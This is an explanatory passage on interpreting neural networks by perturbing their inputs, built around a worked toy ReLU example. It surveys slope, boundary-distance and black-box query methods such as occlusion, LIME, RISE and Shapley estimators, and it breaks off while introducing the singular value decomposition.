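# Interpreting neural networks through small input changes that cause large output changes

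## What the method looks for and how change is measured

Sensitivity-based interpretation is a family of methods for studying a trained neural network. An investigator makes small, deliberate changes to an input, called perturbations, and measures how much the output changes. The aim is to find sensitive regions, the parts of the input space where small perturbations cause large output changes. Investigators hope to learn from these regions which input features the network relies on, and at what values those features begin to matter. The methods apply to image classifiers, networks that score rows of a table, and language models.

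*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a hypothetical customer who is told that she was refused a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that she would have been offered one if she earned £45,000. She then knows where the lender's decision changes near her own case, without needing to know how the lender's rule works.

### What a network computes and who can see it

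A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input numbers are pixel brightnesses; for a loan application, they are figures such as income and age; for text, they are codes that stand for words or pieces of words. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. A classifier with only one score outputs "yes" when the score passes a threshold.

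A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(10·x1 − 5) − ReLU(10·x1 − 6) + 0.1·x2

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" when f is above 0.5. If x2 is held at 0 and x1 rises from 0, the output stays at 0 until x1 reaches 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on. The output then climbs to 0.5 at x1 = 0.55 and to 1 at x1 = 0.6, where the second ReLU switches on and cancels any further rise. Changing x2 can add at most 0.1 to the output.

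How an investigator finds the steep part depends on their access to the network. White-box access means being able to read the weights and compute slopes from them. With the formula above, an investigator can see that the output's behavior changes at 0.5 and at 0.6. Black-box access means being able only to submit inputs and see outputs. Each submission is a query. Eleven queries at x1 = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would return 0 six times and then 1 five times, which places the change somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 but doesn't show its shape. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses "black box" more loosely, for any model too complex for a person to follow, even if its workings can be inspected. A network with published weights can be a black box in that looser sense and still allow white-box access.

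In the example, the sensitive region nearly describes the whole network. The answer depends on whether x1 exceeds about 0.55, and x2 can change it only when x1 is between 0.54 and 0.55. Inferring a network's overall behavior from its sensitive regions is less safe for larger networks. Even in the example, no small perturbation has much effect at x1 = 0.9, although the "yes" there depends on x1. An abrupt change may also occur where no real input falls. Wachter and colleagues discuss image classifiers that switch to a different class after a barely perceptible change, and they report the informal explanation that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Such a change is a real property of the classifier, but it may not show how the classifier handles ordinary photographs.

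### Origins in sensitivity analysis

Engineers and statisticians asked the same question of other models long before neural networks were in wide use. Their field, sensitivity analysis, studies how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that the field began in 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association between two non-linearly related variables. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. In the early 1970s, Cukier and co-workers introduced Fourier analysis to separate the effects of many inputs. In 1993, Ilya Sobol' published a way to split the variance of an output into shares due to single inputs and shares due to combinations of inputs.

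The field has long been divided between local analysis, which examines small changes around one setting of the inputs, and global analysis, which varies all inputs together over wide ranges. Tarantola and colleagues favour global analysis because inputs that have no effect when changed one at a time can matter when changed together. They complain that local methods still dominate in almost every discipline.

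*NeuralSens* (2020), which presents sensitivity analysis for neural networks, traces the method of taking slopes of outputs with respect to inputs back to a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers, working largely apart from the older field, reinvented some of its tools. Some projects combine the two fields. *NNVA* (2019), for example, describes a neural network trained to stand in for a simulation of yeast cells. The network's slopes are then used to assess the simulation's 35 input parameters.

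An engineer can reasonably run a physical model at any combination of inputs. A neural network, however, is trained only on the combinations in its data, and much of its input space contains few or no training examples.

### Slopes, boundaries and jumps

A network can be called "sensitive" in three senses, which need not occur together. Its score may have a steep slope near an input, meaning that the score changes quickly as the input changes. The input may be close to a decision boundary, the set of inputs where a classifier switches from one answer to another. Or the output may jump between two discrete inputs, such as two words or two categories, with nothing in between.

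Moving the threshold in the example shows the difference between a steep slope, where the score changes quickly, and a boundary, where the answer changes. Suppose the network answered "yes" only when the score was above 2. The ramp between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.6 would be as steep as before, but no input would reach the threshold, so the answer would be "no" everywhere. Now suppose the threshold were 0.05. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.49 the score is 0.049, so raising x2 by a little over 0.01 flips the answer, even though the slope there is only 0.1.

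Slopes can miss the effect of a discrete input. Suppose x1 records a yes-or-no field as 0 or 1. Switching it moves f from 0 to 1, the largest effect x1 can have, but the slope with respect to x1 is zero at both values because the whole ramp lies between them. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* that slopes suit categorical inputs too, because a network receives categories as numbers and computes with them as if they were continuous. Networks do compute this way, but the example shows that the slopes can still be misleading. For discrete inputs, it is safer to compare the outputs at the values that can occur.

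### The measures

All the measures start from a ratio. Take an input x and a perturbed input x′, and divide the change in output by the size of the perturbation:

difference quotient = |f(x′) − f(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of changes. The quotient requires only two queries, but its value depends on the length of the step. If x1 increases from the point (0.3, 0) in the example network, a step of 0.1 gives a quotient of 0, 0.25 reaches the middle of the ramp and gives 2, 0.3 gives 3.3, and 0.7 overshoots the ramp and gives 1.4. None of these equals 10, the slope of the ramp. The quotient for a single ReLU also depends on the step and can differ from the slope. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives the ratio for a step from a negative number y₀ to a positive number y as y/(y − y₀).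 A step from −1 to 1 therefore gives one half, although the ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it.

Shrinking the step towards zero gives the slope at a point. The input gradient collects the slopes of one output with respect to every input number:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2, …, ∂f/∂xd)

In the example, the gradient is (0, 0.1) on the flat parts and (10, 0.1) on the ramp. Horel and colleagues justify the gradient as a local explanation by the first-order approximation. Near a point x⁰, the change in f is roughly the sum of each slope times the change in its input. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear inside each one, so the approximation is exact for changes that stay within one region. The example has three regions, and the gradient in one can't be used to infer the gradient in the next. The section on white-box methods covers how software computes gradients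 and where they mislead.

When a network has several outputs, a table of slopes replaces the list. The Jacobian J has one row for each output and one column for each input:

J_ij(x) = ∂f_i/∂x_j

If the example network output f as its score for "yes" and 1 − f as its score for "no", its Jacobian on the ramp would have rows (10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1).

The local Lipschitz constant moves from a point to a region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it as the largest difference quotient between any two points x and y of a region X:

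L(f, X) = sup ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over all x ≠ y in X

Here sup means the smallest value that no quotient exceeds. They also prove that this value equals the largest size the Jacobian attains in the region. At the corners of a ReLU network, where the slope is undefined, they use the Jacobians of nearby points and mixtures of those Jacobians. In the example, L is 0.1 over the region where x1 is below 0.5, and just over 10 for the full square.

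The distance to the decision boundary measures something else, namely how little must change before the answer does:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r gets a different answer from x

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses this definition. The boundary point this search finds is called a flip point. In the example, the boundary is the line x1 = 0.55 − 0.01·x2. Finding the boundary in a large network requires specialized methods.

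| Input (x1, x2) | Score | Answer | Input gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0 | no | (0, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| (0.51, 0) | 0.1 | no | (10, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| (0.58, 0) | 0.8 | yes | (10, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| (0.9, 0) | 1 | yes | (0, 0.1) | 0.35 |

The Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on the distance. If the score is m away from the threshold and L holds throughout the surrounding region, no perturbation smaller than m/L can flip the answer. Jordan and Dimakis note that researchers therefore use Lipschitz bounds to certify that a classifier withstands attack. At (0.3, 0), the gap is 0.5 and L is about 10, so the bound is about 0.05. The bound holds, but it is only a fifth of the true distance, 0.25, because it is calculated as if the slope were at its steepest all the way to the threshold.

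### Average and worst case

A measure of change can describe the typical case or the worst case, and this choice applies separately to the inputs and to the directions of perturbation.

The simplest way to summarize slopes over many inputs is to average them. If the inputs to the example network are spread evenly over the square, the average slope with respect to x1 is 1, although the slope is 0 on nine tenths of the square and 10 on the rest. Horel and colleagues average the squared slopes and take the square root, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel, and then rescale the results to add up to 100. For the example, this gives x1 about 97 and x2 about 3. They tested the measure on artificial data generated by cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100 plus noise. In a network trained on these data, X3 scored twice as high as X4, and X5 scored close to zero, as the formula implies.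 X3, X4 and X5 have constant slopes in that formula, so averaging loses no information about them, but it describes a narrow ramp like the one in the example network less well. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) objects that importance figures of this kind carry little information about where in the input space the sensitivity lies, and offers curves that show how it is distributed.

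The worst perturbation points along the gradient, whereas a random one mostly does not. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure average sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They show that if each input number receives independent random noise of small variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖²_F. The total noise in this calculation grows with the number of inputs. If the total length of the perturbation is fixed instead, the worst perturbation typically moves a single score √d times as far as a random one, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 1.4 for two inputs and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input numbers.

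The same factor applies to distances. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proves that for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, the size of the random noise needed to change the answer grows as √d times the distance to the boundary, and extends the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundary is locally almost flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers an intermediate case, in which an adversary can choose the best perturbation but only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. When the boundary curves little, this perturbation must be longer than the unrestricted best by a factor of about √(d/m), so an adversary with 100 random dimensions out of 10,000 needs roughly ten times the length. A network that resists random noise may therefore still have a boundary very close to the input, and a test with random noise alone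 will seldom find it.

A measure can also combine the worst case and the average. The 2015 analysis defines a classifier's robustness as the distance to the boundary in the worst-case direction, averaged over inputs. A single input very close to the boundary hardly changes this average. By contrast, the margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is the smallest such distance over all the training points.

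### Choices before the search

Each of these measures contains a norm, usually L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 (the straight-line length) or L∞ (the largest single change). In the example, the three give nearly the same distance from (0.3, 0) to the boundary, 0.25 by L1 or L2 and 0.2475 by L∞. With many inputs, they can differ greatly. Changing all 150,528 numbers of the image by 0.01 has size 0.01 by L∞, 3.9 by L2 and about 1,505 by L1. Changing one number by 1 has size 1 by all three, so it is the larger change by L∞ and the smaller by L1. A search under L1 therefore tends to return changes to a few inputs, which people can read, and a search under L∞ returns changes spread over all of them.

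The scaling of the inputs affects the result as much as the choice of norm. At the input (0.545, 0), the example network's score is 0.45, and the nearest boundary point is 0.005 away, almost entirely along x1. Now suppose x2 is a length in metres, and we record it in kilometres instead and raise its weight from 0.1 to 100 so that every object keeps the same score. The nearest boundary point now has almost the same x1, but its x2 is about 0.495 metres higher, because half a metre is now recorded as only 0.0005. The slope with respect to x2 has also risen to 100, ten times that of x1, so both measures now single out x2 instead of x1, although the network's decisions are the same.

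Wachter and colleagues met this problem with real records. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT (the law school entrance test) and their race, then asked for the nearest change that would bring the prediction to exactly average. The answers for two of the students, with race held at its recorded value, were:

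| Distance that Wachter and colleagues minimised | Student with grade 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | Student with grade 2.7, LSAT 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, raw units | grade −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | grade 8.4, LSAT 20.6 |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | grade 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | grade 2.9, LSAT 34.1 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | grade 3.7, LSAT 32.4 | grade 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

When distance is measured in raw units, a change of one grade point counts no more than a change of one LSAT point, so the search changes the grade, even to values no student can have. Scaling the features shifts the change to the test score, and combining scaling with L1 distance leaves the grade unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommend scaled L1 distance as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the task. Each feature's change is divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that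 a few extreme records cannot distort, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely across the data.

Besides the impossible grades, the search at first returned other implausible inputs, such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. Limiting race to between 0 and 1 would still have allowed fractions, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the result closer to the original input. The search then changed race to white for every black student in their table, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race.

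The limits are harder to draw for continuous inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues note that a prediction far from any data still accurately describes what the model outputs, but reflects nothing in the world that produced the data. One remedy is to compute slopes only where training data are dense. This choice can decide the result. If every real record had x1 below 0.5, averaging the example's slopes over those records would give x2 all of the importance. Novak and colleagues found a related pattern in image classifiers in 2018. They followed closed paths through the input space of a network trained on handwritten digits, some passing through training images and some through random locations, and found that the network was much steadier near the training images than away from them. Their experiments covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer,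 and left more complex designs to later work. For networks like theirs, a search over all possible inputs will find many sensitive regions that no real image comes near. Those regions may be what someone wants when asking how a system will respond to a broken sensor, but not when asking how it treats loan applicants.

The last choice is which output to measure. Generated text needs its own measures, but for a classifier the output can be the raw score, a probability or the final answer. Classifiers commonly convert raw scores to probabilities, which stretches some differences and flattens others. Suppose the example network's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−20(f − 0.5))). At x1 = 0.51 the score has a slope of 10, but the probability is still near zero and has a slope of about 0.07. At x1 = 0.55 the score's slope is still 10, while the probability's slope is 50. The probability therefore rises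 sharply at the boundary even though the score rises at a constant rate. Novak and colleagues used probabilities because they found that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The final answer has zero slope everywhere except on the boundary, where its slope is undefined. If a classifier returns only its final answer, an investigator with black-box access can estimate the distance to the boundary but not how steeply the score rises on the way there.

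## Searching when only the outputs can be seen

Many commercial models allow only black-box access, and some return a final answer without a score. Black-box search methods submit different inputs, so they need different numbers of queries.

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest procedure, the investigator records the network's output for a real input, then changes one feature at a time, recording the new output and restoring the feature before changing the next. With d features this takes d + 1 queries, so a loan application with 20 fields needs 21. The procedure suits tables with few fields, where the investigator can choose realistic changes, such as one more year of employment.

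Finite differences turn this procedure into an estimate of the input gradient. The investigator adds a small step h to input i and divides the change in output by h:

slope_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

Here e_i is a change of 1 in input i and 0 in all the others. A central difference steps h both ways from x and divides the difference in outputs by 2h. It takes 2d queries and is more accurate where the function is smooth. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses central differences with a step of 0.0001 to get reference slopes for a known formula made of sines, cosines, squares and products.

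A trained ReLU network has corners, and there the choice of step matters more. In the example network, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, three steps in x1 from the point (0.45, 0) give three different slopes:

| Step in x1 | Output after the step | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The steepest true slope is 10. The step of 0.01 correctly measures the slope at 0.45, which is zero, but misses the ramp that starts at 0.5. No step from 0.45 can measure more than 6.7, because every step that reaches the ramp also covers a flat stretch. To measure 10, both queries must land between 0.5 and 0.6. Trying several step lengths from several starting points therefore helps. If the measured slope changes a lot with the step length, the function bends or jumps nearby.

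Rounding limits how small the step can be. A step of 0.01 in x2 changes the example's score by 0.001. If the service rounds its scores to two decimal places, it returns the same number as before, and the measured slope is 0 instead of 0.1.

For images, the main obstacle is the number of queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers (three per pixel), and estimating one gradient by finite differences takes one query for the original image plus one for each number, or 150,529 in total. At a tenth of a second per query, that takes more than four hours. Software that can read the weights can compute the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

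An investigator can save queries by changing all the numbers at once in a random direction. They measure the slope along that direction, multiply the direction by the slope, repeat this for k directions and average the results, which takes k + 1 queries. The average is only weakly aligned with the gradient when k is much smaller than d. The cosine of the angle between them is about √(k/(k + d)), which is 0.08 for the image and 1,000 directions. That is close to a right angle, so the estimate is nearly useless for ranking pixels. Random directions are much better for measuring how steep the function is overall. If the function is close to linear over the step, about 100 directions give the length of the gradient with a typical error of 7%, however many inputs there are.

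### Covering parts of the input

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so an investigator can change them together. In occlusion, the investigator slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. Using a grid of 7 by 7 patches reduces the 150,529 queries to 50. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, trace this line of work to a study by Zeiler and Fergus that put grey masks over images.

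Occlusion suits images in which the network relies on one compact area. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols describe a classifier that recognised horses unusually well because some of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Covering the tag with a patch should have exposed the fault at once. However, the investigator has to choose the patch size in advance. A large patch locates the tag only roughly, and a very small one may leave enough of it visible to keep the score high.

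RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers many places at once with random masks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives its formula as:

importance = (1 / (N·E[M])) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_i)·M_i, over N masks

Each mask M_i holds a 1 for every visible pixel and a 0 for every hidden one, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the chance that a pixel stays visible. A pixel's importance is the average score of the images in which it was visible. The usual number of masks for ResNet50, a common image classifier, is 8,000, while *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses 256 in a set-up where occlusion takes 49 queries.

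Both methods spend most of their queries on parts of the image that turn out not to matter. Hierarchical perturbation, which Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, introduced, splits only the parts that do:

1. Lay a coarse grid over the image. Replace each overlapping block of two by two cells with the block's own average colour, one block per query.
2. Wherever the score falls, add the size of the fall to a map of the image.
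3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map.
4. Halve the size of the cells, and query only those blocks that contain a value at or above the threshold.
5. Repeat until the blocks reach a minimum size or none passes the threshold.

For a 224-pixel image, these rules give an 8 by 8 grid and 49 queries in the first round. If every block passed, the two remaining rounds would take 225 and 961, so the search takes at most 1,236 queries, including one for the original image. In Cooper and colleagues' 2021 tests on ResNet50, the search took 0.94 seconds per image, against 25.87 for RISE with 8,000 masks. The maps were similar in quality, with the highest point falling inside the labelled object in 54.6% of cases, against 55.6% for RISE.

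The AI researcher Jessica Rumbelow, who applies the method to text prompts, compares it to a binary search with a threshold. It works best on long inputs where few parts matter. She estimates that it can take four times as many queries as changing the parts one by one if every part matters and the threshold is badly set.

### Fitting a simple local model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. The investigator makes many randomly altered copies of the input, queries the network on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the explanation. For images, the copies hide random sets of superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the parts of the calculation, which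 amounts to:

explanation = the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g fits the network's outputs, π_x is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Each copy requires one query. *FIMAP*, a 2021 paper by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, puts the total for LIME and similar methods at thousands of queries per explained case. LIME suits tables and images when the user wants a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight.

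Choosing how far the copies may be from the input raises the same problem as choosing a step size. In the example network, suppose the copies are spread evenly around x1 = 0.45 and weighted equally. If they all lie within 0.05 of that point, the fitted slope is 0. The slope is 1.6 for a range of 0.1, 2.7 for 0.2, and 1.6 again for 0.45. It never comes near the ramp's slope of 10 because the fitted line averages the ramp with the flat parts on either side. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the range is hard to set, particularly when there are many features.

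### Halving the distance to a boundary

Repeated halving finds a small input change that changes a model's answer, even when the model returns only its final answer. The investigator starts with two inputs that have different answers, queries the point midway between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different answers, and repeats.

In the example, (0.3, 0) gets "no" and (0.9, 0) gets "yes". The first four midpoints are x1 = 0.6 (yes), 0.45 (no), 0.525 (no) and 0.5625 (yes), so the boundary lies between 0.525 and 0.5625. After ten queries, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. Ten queries also narrow the gap between two images by the same factor of 1,024, because the number of inputs makes no difference.

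Halving finds a point where one line crosses the boundary. That point is seldom the boundary point nearest the original input, so its distance from the input is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds only one of the crossings. The method suits comparisons between two similar cases, such as two applicants who received different decisions. It suits photographs less well, because the midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog looks like a double exposure. It also can't halve the difference in a yes-or-no field, which has no middle value.

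### Screening the whole input space

The procedures so far explain a single input. Two methods from sensitivity analysis rank the inputs over their whole range.

Max Morris's method repeats the one-at-a-time procedure from many random starting points. At each start, the investigator moves every input once, in random order, by a fixed large step, and divides each change in output by the step to get that input's effect. With r starts and d inputs, this takes r(d + 1) queries, or 210 for 10 starts and 20 inputs. Inputs with a small average effect (ignoring signs) are candidates for removal. A wide spread in an input's effects suggests that its influence is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

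The step size can mislead here too. A common choice allows each input the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a step of 2/3. In the example network, every such step in x1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the measured effect is always 1.5. For x2 it is always 0.1. These effects rank the inputs correctly, but their lack of spread would normally mean that the output rises in a straight line. Here the output rises only while x1 is between 0.5 and 0.6.

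Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the output:

S_i = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

T_i = E[Var(f | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(f)

S_i is the share of the output's variance that input i explains alone, and T_i adds the share it explains jointly with other inputs. In the example, x1 explains 99.6% of the variance and x2 explains 0.4%. T_i is larger than S_i when input i affects the output in combination with other inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when exactly one of two yes-or-no fields is "yes". If the fields are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", S_i is 0 and T_i is 1 for both fields.

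A standard scheme for estimating both indices takes N(d + 2) queries, where d is the number of features and N is often 1,000 or more. With 20 features and N = 1,000, that is 22,000 queries, so investigators often use Morris's method first to discard features that have no effect. Both methods normally vary the features independently, which produces unrealistic records when features are related. Investigators can also compute the indices for regions of a single image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports competitive results from 492 queries per image, against about 8,000 for RISE.

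### Signs of a misleading result

**Features that matter only together.** Suppose a classifier recognises a kitchen by a microwave or an oven, and a photograph shows both. Covering either one changes nothing, because the other is enough, so a one-at-a-time search scores both at zero. If the classifier needs both, covering either removes the whole score, and the two effects add up to twice the real total. In each case, one more query with both objects covered shows that the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical perturbation misses such combinations because it covers one place at a time. RISE can detect them if it uses enough masks.

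**Unnatural replacements.** The network may never have met a grey square in training, so the score may fall because of the square itself rather than what it hides. Tables have the same problem. *Regional Explanations* points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so an altered copy might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the ranking changes when the investigator switches from grey to a blur or the local average, the replacement is affecting the result. Cooper and colleagues found only a small difference in their tests, where the local average was about 1% more accurate than zeros or a blur.

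More natural replacements can make an explanation less repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ordinary LIME with two versions that fill in a plausible background. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, agreement between rankings was 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.852 and 0.723 for the two inpainting versions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

**Results that change with the random seed.** LIME, RISE and random directions all draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different results. As *Green LIME* (2025) explains, fixing the seed makes LIME return the same answer every time. This hides the variation without making the answer more accurate. Rerunning the method with different seeds and comparing the rankings is better. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of runs. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*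 (2025) ran LIME 20 times on each case, which multiplies the number of queries by 20.

A user who sees an explanation change may not know whether the model or the explanation method is unstable, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) observes. The user can find out by submitting the same altered copies to the model twice. If the outputs match, the variation comes from the explanation method's sampling. Agreement between runs rules out only sampling noise. Hierarchical perturbation, for example, has no random element, so it gives the same explanation every time, even when it misses the microwave and the oven.

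### Recent comparisons

Much of the recent work on reducing the number of queries concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Every feature starts at a baseline value, and the real values are restored one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when its real value is restored, taken over all possible orders. In the kitchen example, the microwave and the oven would each get half the credit. An exact calculation for n features takes 2^n queries, so researchers estimate the values from a sample.

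*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) compared estimators of Shapley values on eight datasets, allowing 40 queries per feature. Permutation SHAP samples random orders of the features. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to random subsets of features, and Leverage SHAP picks more informative subsets. Tree MSR, the paper's own method, fits decision trees to the outputs, computes the trees' Shapley values and corrects for the trees' errors. The table gives the average squared error against the true values, multiplied by 10,000.

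| Estimator | Adult dataset | Breast Cancer dataset | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 42.6 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 15.7 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.4 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Tree MSR | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Tree MSR's lead depends on having enough queries for the trees to learn from. With very few queries, Witter and colleagues found that it did worse than Kernel SHAP. For datasets with 30 or more features, they had to explain random forests instead of neural networks, because they could compute the true values only for trees. A method that fits trees probably has an advantage in explaining random forests.

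Comparisons also depend on whether they count samples or queries. In a ten-feature example in *Shapley Values* (2025), Permutation SHAP's estimates vary less than Kernel SHAP's for the same number of samples. But Permutation SHAP uses 20 queries per sample and Kernel SHAP uses two, so Kernel SHAP's estimates vary less for the same number of queries.

All these estimators fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each query based on earlier results, using a statistical model that predicts the results for untried subsets and how uncertain each prediction is. This saves queries, which helps when each call to a model costs money, but the calculations between queries can take hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut that time from 18 hours to less than a minute on a task with 101 features and 2,048 queries, with similar accuracy.

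They then tested ShapleyOG against six estimators with fixed schemes, on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features, using 30 random seeds and budgets of 256 to 8,192 queries. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, and it matched the runner-up, OddSHAP, with as few as half the queries. Other estimators did better on some small tasks. OddSHAP also reached a given accuracy sooner when each query took a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time when each query took a tenth of a second or more.

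For images, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, combined Shapley values with the idea of splitting only the parts that matter. Their method divides an image along its edges and colours, whereas the standard SHAP tool cuts it into rectangles. They compared the two, along with LIME, at 100, 500 and 1,000 queries in seven experiments covering classification, object detection, facial attributes and factory defects. Following the edges gave better scores overall, and the method beat most of its competitors with only 100 queries. However, two of the four quality scores measure overlap with an outline of the object, which a method that cuts along edges will tend to match whether or not the classifier uses the whole object. Rashid and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because every method faces the same test. They also asked 20 people to rank four maps for each of four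 images by how well each map helped them understand the prediction. The new method came first in 51% of the rankings, LIME in 10% and the rectangular version in 6%.

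## What gradients and weights reveal

With white-box access, one calculation gives the exact slopes that the searches above need thousands of queries to estimate. Knowing what to conclude from them is harder, and researchers have argued about it since at least 2017.

### One backward pass

Training software uses backpropagation to find how a network's error changes with each weight. The procedure starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes. Continuing the calculation to the inputs gives the input gradient.

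The example network is f = ReLU(10·x1 − 5) − ReLU(10·x1 − 6) + 0.1·x2. At the input (0.58, 0), the forward pass computes and stores the sums inside the two ReLUs, which are 0.8 and −0.2. The backward pass starts at the output, where the first ReLU has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of −1. It multiplies each weight by the slope of its ReLU, which is 1 for the first because its sum is positive and 0 for the second because its sum is negative. Both sums rise by 10 for every 1 that x1 rises, so the slope of f in x1 is 1·10 + 0·10 = 10. The slope in x2 is 0.1, from the last term.

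The backward pass computes the slopes in the later layers once and reuses them for every input number, so it takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many inputs there are. But each pass covers only one output. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 backward passes to fill in its Jacobian, one for each row.

### The weights allow many slopes and the input selects one

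In a ReLU network, each hidden layer computes h_k = ReLU(W_k·h_{k−1} + b_k), where W_k is the layer's table of weights, b_k its constants and h_0 the input x. A ReLU multiplies its sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it is negative. Write these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D_k. As long as no unit switches on or off, every D_k stays the same, and the whole network is a chain of multiplications plus a constant. The slopes are then

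J(x) = W_L · D_{L−1}(x) · W_{L−1} · … · D_1(x) · W_1

A zero in D_k removes one inactive unit from the product. The constants b_k don't appear in it, although they affect which units are active.

To put the example network in this form, treat x2 as a third hidden unit, which is always on because x2 is never negative. W_1 then has the rows (10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), and W_2 is (1, −1, 0.1). These weights allow four gradients:

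| Units that are on | Values of x1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Third only | below 0.5 | (0, 0.1) |
| First and third | 0.5 to 0.6 | (10, 0.1) |
| All three | above 0.6 | (0, 0.1) |
| Second and third | none | (−10, 0.1) |

No input produces the last gradient, because any x1 large enough to switch on the second unit also switches on the first. With n units that can switch, there are up to 2^n combinations, too many to list for a large network.

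The formula also explains why gradient maps of images often look like outlines. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed this for a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights over the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the same positions are on around every pixel, so the slope is constant. It changes at edges, whatever the filter's weights are.

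### The most sensitive directions

When a network has several outputs, an investigator may want the single perturbation that moves all of them the most. The singular value decomposition finds it by writing the Jacobian as

J = U · Σ · Vᵀ

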